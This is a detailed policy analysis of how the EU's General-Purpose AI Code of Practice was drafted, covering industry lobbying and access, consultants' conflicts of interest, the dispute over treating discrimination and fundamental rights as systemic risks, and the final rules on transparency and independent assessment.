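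The investigation is less convincing on how much the companies' access changed the text. Its best example is that Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to make discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. It also found that firm duties on copyright had become duties to make "reasonable efforts", as companies had wanted. These changes show that the drafters moved towards the companies on these points, but not that the workshops were the reason, since the lobbying papers went to national governments and the Commission was already promising business an "innovation-friendly" AI Act. "Big Tech" is also too narrow a term for the companies with extra access, which included Mistral and the Finnish company Silo AI. The largest companies' particular advantage was staff, as many non-profits had one or two people to follow the whole process.

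### The view that industry was outnumbered

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Laura Caroli made the same point in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. She put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants and warned that a code written against the companies would have no legitimacy, because they could decline to sign it.

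The AI Office selected independent experts to chair the working groups, and campaign groups commented on the chairs' drafts like everyone else. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is therefore misleading when it describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

Caroli's figure may well be right, but numbers mattered little because the process had no votes. Popular questions rose to the top of the list in Slido, which may have helped the larger side a little. But the companies could refuse to sign, and no campaign group could make a comparable threat. Meta said in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be a joke, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to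 sign. The companies would have had this advantage even if the AI Office had invited everyone to every workshop.

Caroli's comparison of the first two drafts shows that the drafters made concessions to industry in the second but also asked more of it. They limited the cases in which companies would need outside assessors before release, and added that reporting an incident was not an admission of wrongdoing. But they also asked companies to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year, and to give the authorities much more information about training data, including how they had acquired the rights to it, which was a clear gain for authors. The large concessions to companies came in the third draft.

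The chairs described their first draft as a collaborative effort by hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society. In spring 2025, several experts involved in the drafting still believed that the sides could find some common ground, Agence Europe reported. The result gives this defence of the process some support. Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, said in the group's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the final version was more balanced than the drafts. She still thought that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

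Industry associations were unhappy with the same text. On the day of publication, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained in *AI Act* (2025) of "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It accepted that the safety measures had become simpler. But it considered the code too prescriptive and broader than the law, and found the final rules on copyright complaints worse than before, according to IAPP. It also criticised the months of delay, which left companies three weeks to prepare.

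CCIA Europe objected mainly to the code's requirements and timing, while the campaign groups also objected that they could not talk to the people writing it. Complaints from both sides therefore do not make the process fair. The companies had better access, but they still did not get everything they wanted.

### The last weeks before publication

After 30 March the chairs worked on the final version without publishing another draft. The law had set a deadline of 2 May for the finished code, which the Commission missed by ten weeks. The difference in access seems to have grown during that period.

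At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which took part in the Code process. They did not name a source, but in July five MEPs from several parties, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had both worked on the AI Act, made a similar claim. They wrote to the Commission that most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft", although nobody had consulted Parliament on the late changes.

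The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* describes how the Council learned from a Commission presentation that the drafters planned to delete measures on public transparency. The Council then wrote to Virkkunen with human-rights and civil-rights groups to have them restored.

If the reports are accurate, this was a more serious inequality than the workshops. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and promised a record of them, and everyone could comment on the draft that followed. In June there was no later draft to comment on. A company with the full text could check every sentence and ask for changes, while a campaign group could object only to changes it had heard about. Regnier made his denial weeks earlier, so he was not responding to these reports.

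Benifei nevertheless said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version, and that providers had obtained important concessions too. Late pressure therefore worked for both MEPs and providers. The Commission could not easily ignore people such as the MEPs who had negotiated the law, but most of the 1,000 participants did not have that kind of influence.

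### The complaint about the Commission's consultants

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained separately to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's hiring of consultancies to support the drafting. The Commission had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The two watchdogs argued that the consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected them, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

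The investigation had described these organisations' ties to technology companies. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which advertises its partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

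According to people who dealt with the consultants, they prepared meetings, handled communications and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised some of the written comments for the drafters. A person who summarises hundreds of submissions can make an objection look marginal, but the watchdogs did not show that any summary was biased, and the independent experts wrote the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the watchdogs consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view.

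The Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict of interest. It is not known what the three organisations declared or whether anyone checked. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had performed, and the other two did not respond. When the watchdogs went to the Ombudsman, the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

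Neither a reply from the Commission to the complaint nor a decision by the Ombudsman appears to be public. An earlier case suggests that the Ombudsman would be more likely to criticise the rules than to find against the Commission. In 2020, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's hiring of the investment company BlackRock for a policy study, but said the rules on conflicts of interest were not strict or clear enough, Agence Europe reported.

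The Ombudsman did open an inquiry into a different complaint about the code in February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, an MEP complained that the code excused companies from some of the energy reporting that the Act requires. The Commission had told the MEP that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position. If the Commission is right, a group that failed to get a fault corrected during the drafting would have to wait for the code's next revision.

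## Why did fundamental rights become the main dispute over the Code of Practice?

The third draft of the Code of Practice, dated 11 March 2025, shortened the list of risks that developers of the most powerful models would always have to assess. The drafters moved large-scale discrimination from this list to an appendix of risks that were optional to assess, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, such as fake nudes of real people. By the end of the month, digital-rights groups, children's-rights campaigners and eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act had protested. They believed that the drafters had misread the Act, and only one round of written comments remained.

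### The lists in the four versions

The AI Act requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and leaves it to the Code to specify which risks those are. How much work a company had to do therefore depended on which risks were on the Code's compulsory list. Under the second draft, a company would have had to divide each risk it identified into tiers, name a tier it considered unacceptable and describe its safeguards. For discrimination, the unacceptable tier might have been a certain gap between the share of men and the share of women a model recommends for interview.

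The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that developers would have to consider: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Privacy appeared only among the examples of further risks that developers "may identify". The drafters had not decided what to do about sexual abuse material and intimate images, and asked participants for their views.

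The same experts kept discrimination in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 and described it more fully, excluding deliberate misuse. Their examples included a model that organisations use widely for high-stakes automated decisions, and a model that passes an illegal pattern on to the many applications other firms build on it, as in the recruitment example.

The third draft left only four risks compulsory. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) quoted the list of optional risks at length and called it "shockingly broad". The list included freedom of expression, critical infrastructure, financial stability and democratic processes, as well as the risks that caused most of the protest.

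| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Developer must consider it |
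| Privacy | Example of a further risk | Developer must consider it | Optional | Developer must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Developer must consider them | Optional | Developer must consider them |

The third draft downgraded discrimination more than the other risks, because only discrimination had been compulsory before. The second draft had committed developers to considering the others, and the third offered them only for "potential consideration". Campaigners often said simply that the third draft had downgraded all of these risks.

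Developers still had to consider a risk listed in the appendix if it was reasonably foreseeable, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which the organisation's European office wrote a week after the draft came out. But they were to select it for full assessment only if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT Europe objected that this actively discouraged companies from assessing harm to fundamental rights. It made one mistake, reporting that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether when the optional list included "risk to the environment".

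The compulsory list also mattered beyond the Code's signatories. The drafters intended the Code to serve until European standards bodies had written technical standards for these models. In a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, reproduced by CDT, the civil-society participants complained that the third draft had become unfit as a basis for those standards. An omission from the list in 2025 could have carried over into the standards and lasted for many years.

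### What counts as a systemic risk?

The drafters' main argument concerned the definition. Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. Capabilities: the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. Impact: it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
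3. Spread: it can spread at scale along the value chain.

The drafters interpreted the capabilities condition strictly, counting a risk as systemic only if it resulted from what the most advanced models can do. Under this interpretation, discrimination by the newest models is not a systemic risk, because a small, outdated model can also rank women lower for engineering jobs.

The drafters' reading was grammatically defensible. The condition about capabilities comes first and stands on its own. The word "or" comes later, inside the condition about impact on the market. A risk can therefore have a significant impact through either wide reach or harm to fundamental rights, but it must still be linked to capabilities.

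The eight negotiators did not address this difficulty in their letter to Virkkunen, which became public on 25 March. They wrote that the drafters had confused the criteria for putting a model in the stricter tier with the risks that its developer must then assess. They quoted the definition's words on reach and fundamental rights but not its opening words, which tie the risk itself to high-impact capabilities.

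The drafting history only partly supports the critics. The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 required a systemic risk to have a significant market impact due to the model's reach "and with" negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. The adopted text replaces this with "or due to", so either reach or negative effects can satisfy the impact condition. For example, a model used by only a few laboratories could help one of them make a dangerous virus. The leaked wording might have excluded this risk because of the model's small reach, but under the adopted wording the threat to public health is enough to satisfy the impact condition.

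The change also made it easier for a threat to fundamental rights to qualify. But both versions open with the same words about capabilities, so the legislators widened the definition without removing the condition the drafters relied on.

The dispute therefore depends on the meaning of "specific to". Read literally, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models cannot cause it. That reading would have excluded much of the drafters' own compulsory list, since weaker models can also write propaganda and malicious code. The drafters kept manipulation and cyberattacks because advanced models can make them much more effective, so in practice they must have asked whether high-impact capabilities make a risk substantially greater.

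Discrimination could pass that test. A model that reads CVs well is more likely to be used to screen thousands of applicants than one that reads them badly, and its biases then do more damage. The drafters seem to have accepted similar reasoning in December 2024. Their second draft listed discrimination among the compulsory risks, which they said they had chosen by considering, among other things, whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model provider could assess it.

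Other parts of the Act also count against the strict reading. Recital 110 lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act for Brando Benifei, wrote that the legislators took this recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. The third draft was thus weaker on bias and privacy than the voluntary G7 code, which France, Germany and Italy had held up as a model in 2023.

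The rules for classifying models also count against the strict reading, under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can put a model in the stricter tier because of its reach, even if its capabilities are not among the most advanced. Such a model would have no high-impact capabilities, so on the strict reading it would pose no systemic risks. The legislators can hardly have intended to put a developer in the stricter tier with nothing to assess.

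CDT Europe also pointed to the duty to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a developer might have had to report a harm it had not been required to look for.

In July 2025, the chairs who wrote the safety part of the Code again defended their reading of the definition. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities its "core component". They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. This is a good reason to raise the threshold, as the chairs also recommended, but it has little bearing on whether the remaining companies should test their models for discrimination.

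On balance, the drafters were right that a systemic risk needs some link to advanced capabilities, but they had no good textual reason to assume that discrimination has no such link. Only the EU's Court of Justice can issue a binding ruling on this, and it gives little weight to negotiators' statements, made after a law is in force, about what they meant. The negotiators' letter was harder to dismiss politically. Members of four of Parliament's political groups signed it, as did Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency, but Dragoş Tudorache, Parliament's other rapporteur, did not.

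They also argued that a code of practice may not change the essential rules of a law. This overstated the legal problem, because the Code is voluntary and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. In practice, though, companies that sign the Code will mostly look for the risks it specifies.

CAIDP called the optional status of fundamental rights "unacceptable" and contrary to Article 56(4), the rule on taking account of affected people. This argument is weaker than the one based on the definition, because the drafters could consider those people's interests and still conclude that other rules protected them better.

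### Does prejudice grow with capability?

Nobody in the dispute denied that models can discriminate. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, a survey of the research, listed biased outputs, privacy violations, sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, edited the report. But a harm can be well established without having much to do with advanced capabilities, and the critics offered very little evidence about whether these harms were related to such capabilities.

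CDT Europe cited research on prejudice against African-American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understand the dialect better, but they can also be more prejudiced against it. If that is right, a harm to fundamental rights increases with a capability, which is the kind of link the strict reading requires.

In the study behind this claim, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African-American English and standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race, and compared the character traits and jobs that the models associated with the writers. The models showed covert prejudice, which appeared in their responses to the dialect but not in what they wrote when asked about Black people. A developer that tested only for openly racist answers could therefore conclude that a larger model was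 less prejudiced than a smaller one, even though its covert prejudice was greater.

CDT Europe concluded from this that risks to fundamental rights "do emerge from high-impact capabilities". The study supports a narrower conclusion because it compared older models of different sizes, the newest of which was GPT-4, while the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models at any given time. The pattern may or may not have continued in later models. The study also covers only one American dialect, so it provides little evidence of how a model treats, for example, the German spoken by Turkish immigrants' children.

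In a later hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, newer models favoured Black candidates. This does not contradict the dialect study, because the experiment indicated race through names and affiliations in the CVs, not through the way candidates wrote. Together, the two results suggest that the direction of a model's bias can depend on the cue and the setting, so they do not support a general rule that more capable models discriminate more.

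One good example is still enough to show that discrimination cannot be excluded in principle. Developers are best placed to check whether the pattern holds for their newest models, because they can test versions of different sizes before release. The second draft contained a precautionary principle for risks that science could not yet assess fully. That principle would have been a reason to keep discrimination on the list until somebody had done those tests.

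### Company practice and harms in finished products

Besides the definition, the drafters gave practical reasons for the change. According to the joint letter, one reason in their explanation of the third draft was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a safety framework that many companies already used. In such a framework, a developer describes the dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do if a model acquires them.

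The joint letter replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters mentioned made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. It referred to frameworks from nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and noted that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise found that the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices, and that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks since the first draft.

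This reply confirms the drafters' premise that a list of catastrophic risks was close to what companies already did. But it undermines their conclusion, because the Code was supposed to explain the duties in the AI Act, and companies had written their frameworks for their own purposes. If anything, a gap in voluntary practice is a reason for a code to cover the subject. The signatories also cited a list of hazards that the engineering consortium MLCommons had drawn up for general-purpose models as evidence that developers could identify such harms in practice.

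Another reason was that harm to fundamental rights arises more clearly in finished products, so the firms that make those products can deal with it better. OpenAI had made a version of this argument in 2022, and the hiring experiment showed that it still has some force.

The critics answered that developers have duties regardless of what other companies in the chain must do. The Act supports them, since its recital on general-purpose models states that the rules for models also apply when somebody builds the model into a system. The signatories of the joint letter added that such harms depend on how a developer trains and adjusts a model. The drafters had also addressed the objection in the second draft, noting that a model's provider could sometimes assess a risk even if it could not reduce it. A model that can find weaknesses in computer networks also usually needs tools and a malicious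 user before it does damage, yet nobody proposed leaving the risk of cyberattacks to downstream firms.

The case for duties on developers is probably clearest for sexual abuse material. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recalled that outside researchers had found such images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used to train AI. The researchers could find them only because LAION had made the collection public. When a dataset is closed, often only the developer can look for such images and remove them.

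However, this is also one of the weakest candidates for a systemic risk under the strict reading of the definition, because people already make such images with fairly modest models. Under that reading, the developer may therefore be allowed to disregard a risk that only the developer can reduce at its source.

### DeepSeek R1 and the other laws

The drafters' remaining reason was that other rules covered the optional risks better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies. CDT Europe examined these laws and found gaps in each.

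DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, illustrates the gaps. According to DeepSeek, R1 was trained with too little computing power to enter the stricter tier automatically, but the AI Office could place it there because of its many users. Suppose the AI Office had done so, DeepSeek had signed the third draft, and the firm in Lyon had built its CV tool on R1.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply to the tool because it helps to select job applicants. They require the Lyon firm to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce by designing its own system differently or providing technical information. CDT Europe concluded that this duty would not cover a defect inherited from the model. That conclusion is too pessimistic for an open model, since the Lyon firm could edit R1 itself, and any firm can choose a different supplier. But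 the Lyon firm would not have to examine DeepSeek's training data for bias. If it used R1 for something outside the high-risk categories, such as drafting letters, it would have hardly any duties concerning fundamental rights.

The fundamental rights impact assessment would not help much either. Only public authorities and private organisations that provide certain services have to carry one out, so an ordinary private employer in Antwerp would be exempt. The EU's later decision to delay the high-risk rules has further weakened the drafters' argument.

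The GDPR, the strongest item on the drafters' list, protects people whose personal data a developer uses. Several European data protection authorities had opened investigations into DeepSeek by March 2025, some covering the R1 model as well as the app. But a model can fall outside the GDPR if it is anonymous, meaning nobody can get personal data out of it. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate their work, has said that authorities must decide this case by case. CDT Europe wanted the Code to turn the Board's general advice into standard practice for developers. In any case, data protection law does not require DeepSeek to find out whether R1 treats men and women differently.

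The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It would cover R1 only if DeepSeek ran such a service and used the model in it. The Lyon firm's tool has far too few users to qualify. Google develops models and also runs a very large search engine, so the law can cover some of its uses of them. But an early analysis of the platforms' reports found that they had concentrated on harm caused by users and neglected risks from the design of their own services.

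The Digital Markets Act is the weakest item. It applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and in March 2025 DeepSeek was not one of them. Even if it had been, the Act would not have required it to assess harm to fundamental rights.

Neither the drafters' list nor CDT Europe's reply included EU equality law, which bans employers from discriminating in hiring, whatever software they use. A woman in Antwerp who was rejected for a job could therefore bring a claim against the employer. But she would first have to suspect discrimination, and winning would not change the model for the next firm that builds on it. The other laws thus cover much of what happens to an individual, especially where personal data are involved, but none of them requires the developer to test a model for discrimination before hundreds of firms use it.

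CDT Europe noticed another problem with the third draft. Developers would have to record how they had looked for bias in their training data, but would not have to show these records to downstream firms. The draft thus left firms such as the one in Lyon to deal with discrimination without some of the information they would need.

### What the final code requires

The drafters gave up the optional appendix in the final version of July 2025 and replaced it with a procedure. A developer that signs the safety chapter has to take these steps before it releases a model in the stricter tier:

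1. List the risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. The developer must start from five types of risk, one of which is risk to fundamental rights. It must also draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of these risks. The possible sources include discriminatory bias and a model's disregard for fundamental rights.
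3. Decide which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. Add the four compulsory risks, whatever the analysis has shown.
5. Assess every risk identified in this way. The developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and releases the model only if the risk is acceptable by criteria it has set and justified in advance.

This improves on the third draft, under which companies could choose whether to consider fundamental rights. A company must now put the relevant risks on its initial list and analyse them. If it finds that one of them is systemic, it must also set criteria for what is acceptable, which the third draft required only for the compulsory risks. It may use criteria other than measurable tiers if tiers do not suit the risk, which gives it slightly more freedom than it has with the four compulsory risks.

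The weak point is the decision about which risks are systemic. Under the European Commission's text, an essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The Californian developer could list discrimination, note that weaker models discriminate too, and conclude that it need not consider the risk further. It would have to interpret the list in good faith and take account of relevant information from the AI Office. But the Code leaves the first judgement to the company, and a strict reading of the criterion gives it a respectable argument for doing less.

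The signatories of the joint letter had asked for the risks they were concerned about to be in "the list of types of systemic risk". In a literal sense, they succeeded, because fundamental rights are one of the five types that every developer must start with. For privacy, sexual abuse material and intimate images, the result is roughly what the second draft had offered. The result is worse for discrimination, which was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts but was then removed and never restored. The compulsory entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as race or sex, but that does not cover a model that merely ranks their CVs lower.

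Under the final transparency chapter, downstream firms can request information they need to understand a model's limitations or to meet their own duties, and the developer must normally answer within 14 days. This would help the Lyon firm if the developer had tested for hiring bias, but a developer that had ruled out discrimination as a risk early on might have no results to share.

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reported that civil-society representatives acknowledged the improvements but remained dissatisfied. Both reactions were reasonable. In the only round of comments left to them, the critics had reversed most of a late change that some of the largest companies had wanted, but they had not changed how the drafters understood the definition.

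In their July statement, the chairs then recommended that the Commission adopt that understanding too, by announcing enforcement priorities under which the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission did so, a developer that listed discrimination and then ruled it out would have little reason to fear a fine.

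## What else did the groups ask of the Code of Practice?

The final code lets a developer make the first judgement about most risks to fundamental rights. The groups' other demands were largely about letting the public, the firms that build on a model, or independent assessors check that judgement. They gained most on outside assessment, which companies had wanted to make optional, and least on public disclosure, where the final text requires less than the third draft did. They also asked for more information about training data and environmental effects.

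### Publishing the safety documents

The groups also wanted the public to see two kinds of document that developers of the most powerful models write under the code. A safety framework sets out the company's general approach. A model report covers one model and explains what risks the company found, what it did about them and why it decided to release the model. The AI Office receives both in full, except what national security law requires a company to remove.

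According to the drafters' notes in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the second draft had required companies to publish redacted versions of both documents. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. The drafters said the new wording was closer to the AI Act, but CDT Europe objected that it made non-disclosure the default. If anything, CDT Europe understated the change, because it described the second draft as only encouraging publication.

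The drafters had a reasonable legal point, since Article 55 of the Act does not require publication. But they noted that companies in the industry already commonly published such documents. Keeping the requirement would therefore have placed little burden on those companies and would have stopped them from abandoning the practice. The new condition lets each company decide initially whether publication is necessary.

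The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the condition and reduced what companies have to publish when it applies.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The document itself, with redactions | A summary |
| Model report | The report or a summary, including methods, results, reasons for release and safeguards | A summary with high-level descriptions of results and safeguards |
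| Sensitive commercial information | Company may remove it if disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society | Company may remove it |
| Models no riskier than an earlier one | No special exemption | No publication necessary |

The five members of the European Parliament who protested in July 2025 also complained that the Commission had allowed public-transparency measures to be removed at the last minute, IAPP reported. The two texts show that the measures were removed but not when, because the drafters published no version in between.

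CAIDP complained that the third draft's transparency rules for all general-purpose models obliged providers to disclose only their contact details and left everything meaningful optional. This is accurate for what that part of the draft required companies to tell the public, but it leaves out the documentation for the AI Office and downstream firms, and the public summary of training data that the Act itself requires. CAIDP wanted the drafters to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout. That would have achieved little here, because the draft encouraged companies "to consider" whether they could disclose more, and the new wording would have committed them only to considering it.

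WITNESS also wanted people to be able to identify AI-generated content and trace it to the model that produced it. The AI Act places transparency duties on companies that offer deepfake tools, but WITNESS argued that these companies would struggle to comply without help from the developers of the underlying models. The groups had made the same argument about bias since 2022. The final safety chapter mentions watermarks only as an example of a technique for monitoring a model after release.

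### Information for the firms that build on a model

The third draft introduced a standard documentation form. For each item, the form indicates whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (Oliver and Bommasani, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Among other things, developers would describe any methods they had used to deal with biases, personal data and illegal or harmful content in their training data.

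CDT Europe welcomed these questions but wanted downstream firms to see the answers, and to get more than the minimal information about training and test data that the draft gave them. Even then, the Lyon firm with the CV tool might have learned little. The question about methods included the words "if any", so a developer that had never looked for bias could say so and still complete the form. The recommended length for the answer on bias was 200 words. Only developers of models with systemic risk had to fill in the section on test results, and they could leave out anything already in their model report. The form had no question about how the model ranks men and women who apply for the same job, which the Lyon firm needs to know.

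The draft also contained a general commitment to give downstream firms any further information they needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. CDT Europe doubted that developers would provide information that the code did not specifically require. The final code partly meets this objection by normally giving developers 14 days to answer such requests. A firm can then at least show that a developer has not replied, though it still has to know what to ask.

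Companies wanted the form to cover less. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that several items went beyond the Act and exposed trade secrets. It proposed that developers give ranges instead of exact amounts of training data and no longer describe how they produce synthetic data. It also proposed that they describe their data checks only where the checks were technically feasible and the law made clear that the material was unsuitable, as with child sexual abuse material. That wording could also have removed the question about bias, since the law rarely makes clear when a dataset is too biased to use.

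According to Verfassungsblog, the final transparency chapter keeps the form and its division of recipients. National authorities cannot ask a developer directly for the documentation. If the job applicant complains to a Belgian authority about the Lyon firm's tool, and the authority wants to see how the Californian developer checked its data, it has to ask the AI Office. The AI Office then asks the developer, giving a legal basis and a purpose and requesting only what is strictly necessary. The applicant would probably never see the answer, because authorities must keep it confidential.

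### Why an assessor can miss what the company left out

The first draft of the code already called for enough independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The third draft required independent assessors to examine every systemic risk the developer had identified, unless its model was sufficiently similar to one already on the market or no qualified assessor could be found.

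The groups disagreed about whether this was progress. CDT Europe called it a welcome extra layer of scrutiny, and the Ada Lovelace Institute said that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves than under the second draft. WITNESS thought the exemptions were still far too generous and would be unprecedented in other industries. The claim about other industries was an exaggeration, since EU law lets manufacturers of many products, such as most toys, check their own compliance if they follow European standards. The Berlin technology think tank interface proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search had found no qualified assessor.

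CDT Europe also pointed out that assessors had to examine only the risks on the company's own list and did not have to check whether the list was complete. A stricter rule on exemptions would not have changed this.

Suppose the Californian company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk and leaves it off the list. It then hires specialists to test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. These assessors have no reason to give the model a thousand CVs and compare the scores of men and women, so their report can be correct and still miss the bias. More time or better access would not help, because they would use both to examine the risks they were hired to assess.

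The final code keeps this limit and makes the assessors' task smaller. In the third draft they were to carry out risk assessments that included tests of the model. Under the final text they only carry out the tests, and the company does the rest of the assessment itself. The code allows two exceptions:

1. The model is as safe as, or safer than, a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests apart from minor increases, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier.
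2. The company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is very close to what interface had proposed, and the suggested search is four weeks long, up from two in the third draft. The first exception has a weakness, which is that the reference can be a model outsiders have never tested. It only has to have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and the company must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception should matter less for the most advanced models, which usually score higher than their predecessors.

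The AI Office can check the assessor's work for omissions because the model report must describe how the company identified its risks. If the company considered discrimination and ruled it out, the Office can see that and question the decision. Whether it does will depend partly on its staffing. In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs who wrote it called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people (European Commission).

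After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the code's rules on responsible conduct. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. This is probably the better way to find a risk the company overlooked, because people outside the company can read the results. But the access is only for studying systemic risks, the company chooses the evaluators by its own published criteria, and the Lyon firm may already be using the model by then.

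### Companies wanted outside assessment to be optional

*Key Considerations* argued that the code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it. It pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act allows either internal or external testing, that few organisations could assess such models, and that the science of testing was immature. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* noted that some industry bodies also called the requirement burdensome.

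The paper was right about the recital, and assessors were scarce enough that the drafters proposed a grace period until November 2025. They also let companies reject assessors who would not protect commercial secrets. But the paper proposed that the code encourage outside assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor was available. A leading AI company would seldom admit that it lacked the expertise. That condition also makes outside assessment a way to buy missing skills, whereas the groups wanted it mainly because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to judge it leniently, however skilled its staff are.

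The drafters kept the requirement in the final code. Among these demands, it is the clearest case of the largest developers not getting what they wanted. The Act still lets companies that do not sign the code choose between internal and external testing.

### The summary of training data

The AI Act itself requires the public summary of training data, so the requirement applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission published the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as "a common minimal baseline". In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it took into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including civil-society organisations.

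The summary lists the main data collections a developer used and explains its other sources, according to the Commission's announcement, which Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) republished in *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. Providers of new models had nine days to prepare before the duty took effect. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to Spain's open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025).

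This meets part of what Liberties asked for in 2024, since developers must now publish some account of their sources. The account does not tell individuals whether their own data were used, and it is of limited use for finding bias because it describes the data without letting people search them.

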